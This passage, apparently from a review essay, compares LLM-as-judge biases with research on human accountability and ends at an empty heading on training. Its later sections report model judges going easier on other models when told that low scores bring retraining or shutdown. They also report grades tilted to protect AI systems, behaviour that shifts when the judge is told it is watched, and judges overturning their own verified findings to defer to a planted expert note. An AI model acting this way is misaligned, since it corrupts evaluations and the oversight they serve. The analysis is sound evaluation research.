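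That commitment can make a judge worse calibrated even as it becomes more accurate. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o picked the answer that people preferred 87.3% of the time with an explanation and 85.9% without. But its probabilities matched the human votes less well with an explanation, with a mean squared error of 0.136 compared with 0.101 without. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and a judge that is nearly certain about every pair cannot reflect that disagreement.

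Asking for an explanation before the verdict also changes the pattern of order bias. Wang and colleagues measured how far GPT-4o's preference moved when the two answers swapped places. On RewardBench, the average movement was almost identical with and without an explanation (0.086 and 0.087), but the average squared movement, which gives more weight to large changes, was 0.083 with an explanation and 0.037 without. Explanations apparently left the total effect of order about the same but concentrated it in a few verdicts that reversed almost completely, whereas immediate verdicts shifted a little on many pairs.

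A tester who counts reversals and one who measures average movement could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning reduces bias. The small shifts are also easier to correct, because averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders cancels much of the effect, whereas averaging two fully committed and opposite verdicts produces a tie.

GPT-4o ranked six answers to each MT-Bench question, either directly or after writing out all the pairwise comparisons. The direct rankings were more accurate (86.8% against 83.7%) but more biased by the order in which the answers appeared.

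### Larger judges without their explanations

The largest Qwen 3 judge that Jayarao's team tested has 4 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the models developers often use as judges. Feng and colleagues tested larger ones, including GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their test suite, SAGE, contains 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. The six answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version.

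SAGE also checks whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three answers matches all its verdicts. SAGE counts how many verdicts would have to change to make a consistent ranking possible.

In the main experiment, every judge gave an explanation before its verdict. Feng and colleagues then repeated the test, prompting the judges for the verdict alone. Most judges became less consistent on both versions of the test. The results varied much more on the hard version, where Qwen3-30B's performance worsened by 52% while DeepSeek-V3 and a few others stayed about as consistent or improved.

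The team thinks weaker models need to explain their judgments and the strongest ones do not, but its own figures fit this poorly. With explanations, Qwen3-30B, the supposedly weaker model, was inconsistent on 41% of the hard pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 47%. DeepSeek-V3 may be more capable in general, but general ability is evidently not the same as consistency as a judge. Removing explanations may have hurt DeepSeek-V3 less simply because it was less consistent to begin with.

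Telling a model to give only a verdict also does not always stop it from reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are designed to reason before they reply, so for them the experiment probably tests the effect of writing a second, visible set of reasons.

SAGE does not check verdicts against known answers, so greater consistency need not mean better verdicts. Feng and colleagues partly address this by comparing the thirteen judges on 599 questions with known labels. Less consistent judges tended to make more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Consistency is therefore useful for comparing models, but a change that makes one model more consistent may not make it more accurate.

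When gpt-oss-120b was tested as a judge at low, medium and high reasoning settings, it became slightly more consistent as the setting rose. This is the closest thing to a comparison of the same large judge with reasoning on and off, but it is only approximate because none of the settings turns reasoning off.

Fixing the criteria in advance helped more. In another experiment, the judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers to that question. This reduced inconsistency under swapped answer order by 16% and incoherent rankings by 11%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise change their standards from one pair to the next, which they call situational preference. Reasoning afresh about each pair does not prevent this, because a judge can give sensible reasons for preferring the concise answer in one pair and the detailed answer in another. A written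 rubric keeps the standard the same across pairs, much as the safety rubrics did for the small Qwen models.

### Cues that still affect a judge that reasons

The size and direction of a bias are easier to see in scores than in reversed verdicts. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, then added irrelevant cues. Favourable cues included a label attributing the answer to GPT-4 and a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. Unfavourable ones attributed it to GPT-2 or said that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful.

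Unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, with the other judges in between. Most of the favourable cues had little effect. This asymmetry appeared under both lenient and strict grading instructions, and with and without a chain of thought, so reasoning evidently did not remove the penalty, although it may have changed its size.

Some cues had the opposite of their expected effect. Llama 3.1 8B scored answers almost half a point lower on average when the prompt said that most reviewers had liked them. The consistency figures for Qwen 3 count any changed verdict, so they don't show whether a judge that reverses its verdict after reading about majority opinion is following the majority or reacting against it, and the two would need different corrections.

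Xu and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of three open judges at the last token of the prompt, once for an original answer and once for the same answer with a cue. The differences between these recordings had a common direction for each type of cue. Adding that direction to the activity for an original answer lowered its score, and subtracting it from the activity for an answer with a cue brought the score back towards normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

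These directions also helped predict unfair scores on three benchmarks that were not used to find them. Given one answer that the judge would mark down unfairly and one that it would not, the predictor correctly identified which was which 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

A judge therefore represents the cue internally, in a form that can change its score, before it writes a word. The internal experiments used judges that scored immediately, so they don't show how reasoning first would affect that representation. Measuring the same direction again after the reasoning and before the score would show this. If it were weaker, reasoning would have removed some of the bias. If it were as strong as before and the verdict had still improved, the reasoning must have helped in another way, such as by making the difference in quality clearer.

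A related experiment suggests that noting a problem in writing may not be enough to correct for it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. The models had to weigh the sources and give their own estimate. Although this task was not grading, a judge must also decide how much credit to give an answer that looks rigorous.

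In one scenario, most of the sources put a company's customer retention at about 82%, but an analyst put it at 49%, based on 2,400 accounts, with a confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is impossibly narrow. It is 0.06 percentage points wide, when a sample of that size should give an interval about 4 points wide.

In the retention scenario, all six models identified this flaw at least 95% of the time when they saw the analyst's claim alone and were asked to review the statistics, but they mostly ignored it in the conversation. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale from 0 (the model follows the other sources) to 1 (it follows the analyst, the lone dissenter). Across three scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 when the analyst's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. Failure to detect the flaw explains part of this, since no model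 spotted it more than 23% of the time in a marketing scenario even in isolation, but it does not explain the results in the retention scenario.

Pradhan and Goley found the same weakness with reasoning on and off. In the retention scenario, models questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of their chains of thought, but still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of those cases. One model described the interval as suspicious and then gave the analyst's figure significant weight. This is partly defensible, because an estimate can be right even if its interval was badly calculated. It is harder to defend the finding that impossible statistics made the analyst more persuasive than a description of the method without statistics did.

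General advice to think critically made almost no difference. A checklist naming the exact statistical checks had mixed effects. Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced blanket scepticism, because no model relied less on the impossible statistics while relying just as much on the valid ones. That standard seems too strict for some of their results. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's reliance on a source with impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while its reliance on one with valid statistics fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. For Qwen 32B, however, the checklist increased reliance on both. The writer of such a checklist must also know in advance which flaw to look for.

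## People who must justify their judgments to others

The students who tasted jams and chose posters wrote reasons that nobody read, because the experimenters threw the pages away. At work, people usually give reasons to someone who can object. A teacher may have to defend a grade to a student, and a court has to explain its rulings.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, conclude that having to justify a judgment to others makes people think harder and more self-critically only under particular conditions. Before they form an opinion, people have to learn that they will need to justify it. They should not know what the audience thinks, and the audience should care about accuracy and more about how people reached the judgment than which judgment they reached. It also helps if the audience is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

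Most of these conditions remove an easy way to satisfy the audience. Someone who knows the audience's opinion can agree with it, and someone who has already taken a position can collect arguments for it. An audience that does not care about accuracy will reward something else. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of forecasters whose audience wanted funny explanations, and who would write comments that did not improve their forecasts. An audience that asks only about results gives people no guidance on how to get them, which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compare to shouting "get a hit" at a batter.

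An ignorant audience may accept a poor argument, and people who find the questions insulting may put their energy into resenting them. When all the conditions hold, the best preparation is to think of the objections a sensible critic might raise, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism.

### Known and unknown audiences

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested whether it matters if people know their audience's views, and if they have already committed to a position. They asked 325 students about four political issues: affirmative action quotas, University of California tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. One group answered anonymously. The experimenter told the others at the start that they would have to justify their opinions to another student in a recorded conversation. Some knew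 nothing about that student's politics, some knew the student was consistently liberal, and some knew the student was consistently conservative.

Half the students wrote their thoughts on each issue for five minutes and then rated the policies. The other half rated the policies first. Trained coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A student who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1, and one who was torn between punishing terrible crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. The attitude scores in the table also run from 1 to 7, and higher scores are more liberal.

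| Audience | Complexity (thoughts first) | Attitude (thoughts first) | Complexity (ratings first) | Attitude (ratings first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 4.80 | 1.64 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 4.68 | 1.39 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 5.49 | 1.32 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 4.37 | 1.47 | 4.67 |

Among students who wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, those who knew the audience's politics shifted their views towards the audience's. Those who did not know thought in more complex ways and did not simply choose the middle of the scale. Among students who had already rated the policies, accountability made thinking less complex, because they built a case for the position they had taken. Tetlock and his co-authors relate this to an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when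 their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

Students who rated the policies before writing down their thoughts did not reliably move towards the audience's view, although they too knew whom they would be talking to. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected people to agree with their audience almost automatically. The agreement seems instead to have come from the five minutes of thinking. Students who expected a liberal partner listed more liberal thoughts per issue than the anonymous group (2.00 against 1.75) and fewer conservative ones (0.49 against 0.78). When the researchers adjusted for these thoughts statistically, the shift in attitudes shrank but did not disappear, so the thoughts seem to explain part of it.

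Outside the laboratory, people usually know a good deal about what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with account managers, researchers and creative staff from real agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

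### First impressions of a murder case

Tetlock's 1983 experiment on first impressions is the standard example of accountability removing a bias. People read the evidence from a murder case, some starting with the incriminating evidence and others with the evidence for the defence, and then judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not have to justify their verdict gave more weight to whatever they had read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect.

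People who knew before they started reading that they would have to justify their verdict showed no primacy effect, meaning they did not give extra weight to the evidence they read first. Tetlock and Boettger note that accountability also improved their memory of the evidence. Neither benefit appeared in people who learned only after they had finished reading that they would have to justify their verdict. These people could still have reconsidered before giving a verdict, so the benefits probably came from reading the later evidence with a more open mind, not from caution about what to say at the end.

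Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, found the same dependence on timing. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire, then predicted those people's answers to other items. Accountability made the predictions more accurate and the participants' confidence more realistic, but only if they knew about it before they saw the 16 answers. The predictions could be checked against people's actual answers, so this is better evidence of improved judgment than the murder case, where accountability removed an order effect, which shows only that it eliminated one source of error.

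Anchoring may respond similarly. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, ran three experiments, one on primacy, one on ethnic stereotyping and one on anchoring, with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers. They proposed that all three biases occur because people stop considering alternatives too early. As this predicts, time pressure strengthened the biases and expecting to be evaluated weakened them.

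### Irrelevant facts about a student called Robert

In all these cases, people do better by considering more of the information they have. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that accountability would worsen judgments when some of the information was useless. They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert and the likelihood that a therapy patient called David was a child abuser.

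Some students read only relevant facts, such as that Robert studied either 31 or 3 hours a week. Others also read that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that his friends considered him honest, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In an earlier test, at least 80% of people had rated each extra fact useless for predicting grades. Half the students expected an interview about how they had used the information, and the other half gave completely confidential answers.

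Irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme, which is known as the dilution effect. The table shows how far the average prediction was from the midpoint, which the experimenters had told students to use if they had no basis for a prediction. The midpoint was 3.0 for grades and 6 on an 11-point scale for child abuse.

| | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
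| Grades, not accountable | 0.58 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Grades, accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Child abuse, not accountable | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Child abuse, accountable | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

When the description included irrelevant facts, accountable students made almost no use of how many hours Robert studied. Their written thoughts suggest that they worked hard to find a meaning in every fact, and that the contrived meanings reduced the weight they gave to his study hours. One student decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another reasoned that someone who plays sport must have a lot of energy, which would help his grades.

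When the additional facts were relevant and all pointed the same way, accountable students made more extreme predictions than the other students (0.78 against 0.67 for grades, and 3.65 against 2.65 for child abuse), so they were not just afraid of extreme answers. Accountability had made them use more information, but it had not made them better at judging which information was useful.

The same students made both predictions, so the close match between the two scenarios is weaker support than two separate experiments would be. Students could reasonably have assumed that they were told about tennis for a reason, although the instructions warned that they might not find the information useful. That assumption also does not explain why accountability should nearly double the effect. Accountable students may have expected the interviewer to ask what they had made of the information about tennis,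 and so prepared for the interview in a way that made their predictions worse.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Having to justify a choice can also lead people to favour the option with the better argument. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson proposed that people who are unsure of their preferences pick the option with the best reasons behind it. Psychologists call this reason-based choice, and it explains why adding an option that nobody wants can change which of the others people choose.

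Here is an invented example with three pairs of headphones.

| | Sound quality (out of 100) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | $120 |
| B | 60 | $80 |
| C (the decoy) | 75 | $130 |

Suppose a buyer undervalues sound quality by one dollar for every two points, or cannot decide whether 20 more points justify another $40. C doesn't help settle that question, and there is no reason to buy it, because it sounds worse than A and costs more. But A beats C on both counts, while B beats it only on price. A buyer who has to explain choosing A can therefore say that it was clearly better than one of the alternatives.

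Simonson found that decoys of this kind draw people towards the option that beats them, and that the effect tends to be stronger among people who expect to justify their choice to others. He also found that an option tends to become more popular when it is the middle one, which makes it easy to defend as a compromise. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite a later study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) in which people who had to justify how they decided changed how they weighted the options' features and were swayed by a decoy.

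This resembles Wilson and colleagues' proposal that students judging the posters gave more weight to features that were easy to put into words. With an audience, the reasons must also sound convincing to somebody else. People who know that their preference is sound may still abandon it if they cannot think how to defend it.

### Answering for the method or for the result

An organisation can ask people to answer for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Most of the early experiments favoured process accountability. According to Patil and her co-authors, it made people less likely to keep putting money into failing projects, more attentive, and better calibrated. One explanation is that people under outcome accountability worry about results they can't control, whereas people under process accountability feel safe as long as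 they use a defensible method.

Accountability often improved some aspects of judgment without improving overall accuracy. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) describes experiments in which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates tested both kinds of accountability on probability judgments. Process accountability did not raise overall accuracy, but it improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true, in another. It also led people to use irrelevant information more often, as the accountable students did with Robert.

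de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, argue that the benefit depends on the structure of the task. In their three studies, people learned to estimate a quantity from several cues. Process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability when each cue simply added to or subtracted from the answer. It had no such advantage when the effect of one cue depended on the others.

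Their explanation is that process accountability encourages cue abstraction, in which people work out how much each cue matters and add up the results. A teacher does this when adding separate marks for argument and style. The alternative is to compare a new case with remembered examples, as when a teacher gives an essay a B because it resembles last year's B essays. Adding up works well when each cue contributes separately, but badly when the effect of one cue depends on another.

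Patil and colleagues doubt that these experiments make a fair comparison. Researchers usually tell the outcome group exactly what standard it has to meet, but tell the process group very little about what counts as a good method. The process group is therefore in effect answering to an audience with unknown views, which is known to encourage careful thought. It also tends to get an interview with someone who shows interest in its thinking, while the outcome group may get only a cash bonus. In a real organisation, where everyone knows the approved procedure, process accountability might just make people follow it.

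### Ten months of forecasting

Chang and colleagues compared the two kinds of accountability over a much longer period, in a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and change their probabilities at any time. They all took a 90-minute course in forecasting methods.

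One group was then held accountable only for accuracy. The process group received a score out of 100. Half of the score reflected habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful and insightful the written justifications were. A hybrid group was held accountable equally for accuracy and process.

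The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives 75% to the correct answer of a yes-or-no question scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The team averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. The last column below converts each score into a probability. A forecaster who gave the correct answer that probability on every yes-or-no question would get the same score.

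| Accountable for | Mean Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Outcome and process | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

The gap between outcome and process accountability was smaller for individual forecasters, and it was not reliable on a second measure of error. The gap was absent on early questions and grew over the season. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judged on their results were free to experiment and keep whatever worked, while people judged on their process stayed close to the guidelines.

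Some of the outcome group's later advantage may come from more frequent feedback rather than from what people had to answer for. The outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group could see which events had happened, but received its detailed accuracy scores only after the season ended.

A separate group of volunteers with no accountability scored 0.411, far worse than the 0.282 scored by an outcome-accountable group in the same part of the study. But the researchers did not assign people to the unaccountable group in the same way, and that group also had no training or feedback. Training seems to have made little difference, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.269, but the lack of feedback could have had a large effect.

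Other forecasters changed their predictions 10.6% of the time after reading a justification from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes improved accuracy, and the average gain was about the same whichever group had written the justification. Answering for their process had made people more persuasive, which helped to spread useful information, but their information was no better than the outcome group's.

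The process group also had a fairly good idea of what its evaluators wanted, unlike most participants in the laboratory experiments, so its weaker accuracy fits the warning from Patil and colleagues about known procedures. Results may differ in other settings. *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020), an eye-tracking study, reports that focusing on process led to better decisions than focusing on outcomes.

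### Explaining how toxic a bug is

Hoffmann and colleagues set out to test whether justification really pushes people towards adding up cues. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate the toxicity of drawn bugs from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. Each feature had a value from 0 to 5. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for the four features, the toxicity was

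(4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d* + 2*abc* + *bcd*) / 8.5

The multiplied terms make the features interact, so raising *a* by one step adds about 0.5 to the toxicity if *b* is 0, but more than 5 if *b* is 5 and *c* is 4. People usually do better on such a task by remembering similar bugs than by adding up features. A second experiment, with 110 people, used the simple sum 4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d*, for which adding up is the better method. If justification encourages adding up, it should hurt accuracy in the first experiment and improve it in the second.

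Training consisted of 250 judgments, and people learned the correct answer after each one. After 20 randomly chosen judgments, people in the justification group had to explain the judgment they had just made so that someone else could reproduce it. They did not know in advance which judgments they would have to explain. The better another person could reproduce their judgments from the explanations, the better their chance of winning a €50 voucher. The first experiment also had a group that stated how much each feature had contributed, to separate the effect of justifying a judgment from that of putting it into words. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs without feedback or explanations.

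| | Error at end of training | Error on new bugs | Share who added up features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting features: justification | 5.5 | 6.2 | 49% |
| Interacting features: stating contributions | 5.2 | 5.7 | 36% |
| Interacting features: control | 5.1 | 5.5 | 44% |
| Additive features: justification | 5.3 | 6.2 | 78% |
| Additive features: control | 5.0 | 5.8 | 87% |

The errors are root mean squares on a toxicity scale from 0 to 50. Hoffmann's team inferred each person's strategy by checking which statistical model best predicted their judgments.

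Having to justify their judgments did not make people less accurate in the first experiment or more accurate in the second, and it did not lead more of them to add up features. In the first experiment, the observed pattern of errors on new bugs was between five and six times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. In the second, it was about 11 times as likely if justification did not improve accuracy as if it did. However, the justification group did slightly worse in every comparison of errors, and one test in the second experiment could not settle whether the groups differed in either direction, so a small harm remains possible.

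People did become less confident in a judgment when they had to explain it. After each judgment, and after the explanation if there was one, they estimated how far off they had been. These estimates were about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation higher when people had to explain themselves, and returned to normal on the next bug. People who only stated the contribution of each feature showed no such drop in confidence.

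Since the occasions were chosen at random, the judgments that people had to explain were presumably no worse than the others. The extra doubt may still have been warranted, because most people seem to have been somewhat overconfident. By the end of training in the first experiment, people typically thought they were off by a little over 3 points, when their root mean square error was above 5, though that measure gives extra weight to large mistakes.

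Accuracy was at most weakly related to how often people gave reasons and to how informative those reasons were. Most explanations mentioned superficial features, which is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people have limited insight into their own judgments.

### Why the bug experiments conflict with earlier work

The second bug experiment used the kind of additive task on which de Langhe and colleagues had found a benefit from process accountability. The results most likely conflict because the studies used different comparison groups. The earlier studies compared people accountable for their process with people accountable for their results, while Hoffmann and colleagues compared people accountable for their process with people accountable for neither. If outcome accountability makes people worse at such tasks, process accountability will look beneficial by comparison even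 if it doesn't improve performance.

Hoffmann and her co-authors acknowledge a weakness in this explanation. Everyone in their experiments earned money for accurate judgments, so the control group was under some pressure for results too. Outcome accountability also does not always do harm, as the forecasting tournament shows. People in the tournament had months to learn from their mistakes, and nobody could have told them the correct method in advance.

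The demand for justification may also have been too weak. People explained only 8% of their judgments, in writing, to someone they would never meet, while de Langhe's participants may have felt more pressure. In the second bug experiment, 87% of the control group already added up the features, which left few people whose approach justification could change.

The experiment also didn't meet the condition that the audience should care about accuracy. The voucher rewarded an explanation that let someone else reproduce the judgment, whether or not the judgment was right. A person who consistently overrated long legs could explain this clearly and have a good chance of winning, so participants had much less reason to look for their own mistakes.

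### When effort helps

Later research confirms that accountability makes people try harder. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, in which the most frequent effect was that people took longer to decide. It reports many desirable effects on individual decisions, though these do not always transfer to public administration. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022) tested professional regulators and students on a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' recall and increased the time they spent on the decision, and they did not overweight the evidence they had read last. These results are signs of care rather than accuracy, which is harder to measure in an ambiguous case.

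However, a review by Hall (2015) links accountability to harms including increased age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Tetlock, who did much of the original research, told the journalist Julie Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical.

More effort improves a judgment if a lack of effort was the problem. People who read the murder case had all the evidence and needed only to keep weighing it after they had formed an impression. The bug raters already had a financial reason to try, but they didn't know the formula, and they could not learn it by having to explain themselves.

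Trying harder can lead people away from a good method. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) in which people who were held accountable for their accuracy relied less on a rule the experimenters had given them and looked for something better. Patil's team sees this as a sign that outcome accountability encourages ingenuity. But the task involved chance, so even the best rule would sometimes fail, and someone who abandons a good rule whenever it fails will usually do worse.

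Extra effort also does little good if people put it into a defence that has nothing to do with accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Under process accountability, people can similarly focus on convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous. The most defensible answer is likely to be the most accurate one only when the audience can recognise a mistake and has no stake in the conclusion.

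Even an audience that cares about accuracy may object to some mistakes more than others. Tetlock and Mellers consider analysts who must decide which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. Suppose an analyst assesses 100 countries with secret programmes and 100 without, and the strength of the evidence follows a normal distribution in each group, with the averages two standard deviations apart. If the analyst raises the alarm whenever the evidence is past the halfway point between the averages, the analyst will miss about 16 programmes and raise about 16 false alarms. An analyst who expects blame only for missed programmes might lower the threshold by one standard deviation. The misses fall to about 2, but the false alarms rise to 50. That may be the right policy if a missed programme is much more dangerous than a false alarm, but the analyst is no better at telling the two groups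 apart.

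## Model judges told what their verdicts will cause

A person who has to justify a judgment can prepare for that conversation. A model judge usually keeps no memory of a verdict after giving it and can't lose a job over it. Any substitute for an audience has to come from the judge's prompt or training.

| Stand-in for an audience | Closest human case | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| A note that someone will review the reasoning | Process accountability | The judge never meets the reviewer or learns the result |
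| A note naming what a high or low score will cause | Outcome accountability | The consequence depends on the score, not on whether it is right, and falls on another model |
| A note giving someone else's verdict | An audience with known views | The other verdict may be useful evidence |
| Training that rewards correct verdicts | Outcome accountability | Training changes the judge itself, which need not expect anything |
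| Training that rewards convincing explanations | Process accountability | The rater sees the text but not the process that produced the verdict |

### Three judges and three consequences

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how model judges' verdicts are affected by a prompt that names a consequence of those verdicts. Three judges rated 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The responses were split equally among good answers, borderline answers (subtly harmful or misleading), refusals and plainly harmful answers. Each judge rated every response under a neutral prompt and under three prompts that each named a different consequence: models with low scores would be retrained, models with low scores would be permanently withdrawn, or models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users. This produced 18,240 judgments.

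On average, judges became slightly more lenient under both threats and under the promise of deployment. The team had expected this from the threats, but had expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter. The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the only judge that reasoned at length. Under the deployment prompt, its rate of "unsafe" verdicts on borderline answers from HarmBench fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. On borderline answers from WildGuard, the other benchmark, the rate rose slightly, from 34.9% to 37.2%.

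The two benchmarks differ in the same way in all 72 comparisons below. Each comparison covers one judge, one kind of response and one consequence.

| | Fewer "unsafe" verdicts | No change | More "unsafe" verdicts | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 |

Gupta and colleagues count 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient and calculate that chance would produce that many less than one time in a thousand. But their detailed results give 56, and 10 of those show no change. The calculation also treats the comparisons as independent, although each neutral result is the baseline for three of them. If a judge happened to be strict in its neutral run, all three will look lenient.

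Averaging each set of three leaves 24 results, of which 17 shift towards leniency, five shift towards strictness and two show no change. If both directions were equally likely, at least 17 of the 22 shifts would be lenient about once in 120 times. That is still some evidence of leniency, but it comes mostly from HarmBench, where all 11 shifts are lenient. On WildGuard, six are lenient and five are strict. The paper's summary also overstates the effect, giving average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points across the two benchmarks, while the detailed results work out at 0.3 to 2.6.

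It is also unclear whether the consequences caused the shift. The neutral prompt was one short sentence, while the other three added a passage, marked as important, about the purpose of the evaluation. The team did not test a passage of similar length that named no consequence. They suggest that training has given models a general tendency to avoid conflict, which would explain why a promise and a threat had similar effects. A simpler possibility is that the judges reacted to something else the three passages had in common.

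Leniency also does not always make a judge worse. When Qwen2.5-72B was told that low scores would lead to retraining, its rate of "unsafe" verdicts on HarmBench fell from 38.7% to 32.7% for borderline answers and from 10.0% to 7.3% for good ones. It missed more harmful answers but raised fewer false alarms. On the normal-curve model used earlier for the weapons analysts, the two groups of answers are about one standard deviation apart with or without the warning, so the judge had moved its threshold but was no worse at telling the groups apart. For DeepSeek-R1's largest shift, the distance fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 standard deviations, so that judge may also have lost some accuracy, though 150 answers per group are too few to be sure.

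### A consequence is not a demand for reasons

Every prompt in the experiment, including the neutral one, asked for a one-sentence reason, and none warned that anyone would question it. The consequences depended only on the score, so they gave the judge no incentive to be accurate. The judge is like a teacher who hears that a failing grade will get a student expelled. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that models tilt their grades about as much to protect a human employee from dismissal as to protect an AI system from shutdown.

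The experiment therefore tests only part of the finding about people. In Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, the audience wants accuracy and will ask how the person reached the judgment. No one seems to have published an experiment in which a model judge is told that it must justify its verdict to such an audience, or that someone will audit it.

The closest evidence comes from models doing tasks other than judging. According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), earlier studies found that telling a model its reasoning will be reviewed can make its explanations longer and its language more cautious without necessarily improving its performance. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models write more formally when the prompt mentions human researchers observing them, and that mentioning AI observers has a weaker effect. These changes in writing style would not by themselves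 make a judge more accurate.

A tester could easily run the missing experiment by telling the judge that an expert will question it about its reasoning, then comparing its verdicts with those it gives after an equally long notice about something irrelevant. Placing the notice before the answers in some trials and after them in others would show whether timing matters, as it did in Tetlock's murder-case experiment. Most language models process text strictly from left to right, so a notice placed after the answers cannot change how the model processed them, though it can still affect the reasoning that follows.

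### When someone has already given a verdict

There is better evidence on how judges respond to someone else's opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied judges that could inspect files, query databases and run code to check another model's work. The researchers added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and was confident that it had failed or succeeded. The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without it.

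Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, then failed the work anyway. The team also ran the kind of control that Gupta's experiment lacks, using a related task and one of the judges. A note that named a source but gave no opinion had about the same effect as an irrelevant note of the same length, so the judge was responding to the stated opinion.

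In 67% of one Claude judge's harmful reversals and 75% of the other's, the judge investigated, wrote down the right conclusion and then sided with the expert, as in the database example. The two open-weight judges more often invented evidence for the expert's view or stopped looking once they found something that supported it. A panel of other models sorted the reversals into these types, so the exact shares are uncertain.

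When students expected to talk to a liberal, both their attitudes and their written thoughts shifted. The Claude judges often changed their verdict while their written findings stayed the same, which looks more like compliance than persuasion.

Some deference is reasonable, because a confident expert is usually worth listening to. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's original verdict was wrong, the note corrected it 30% of the time. Deferring is much harder to defend after a direct check has shown that the expert is mistaken.

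Demanding better reasons did little to help. When Brown and colleagues made Sonnet cite specific evidence for every requirement, the share of correct verdicts it reversed fell only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews reduced that share to 5%, but also cut helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. The researchers knew exactly what would mislead the judge when they wrote the warning, so one written by someone without that knowledge would probably work less well.

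### Training as a form of accountability

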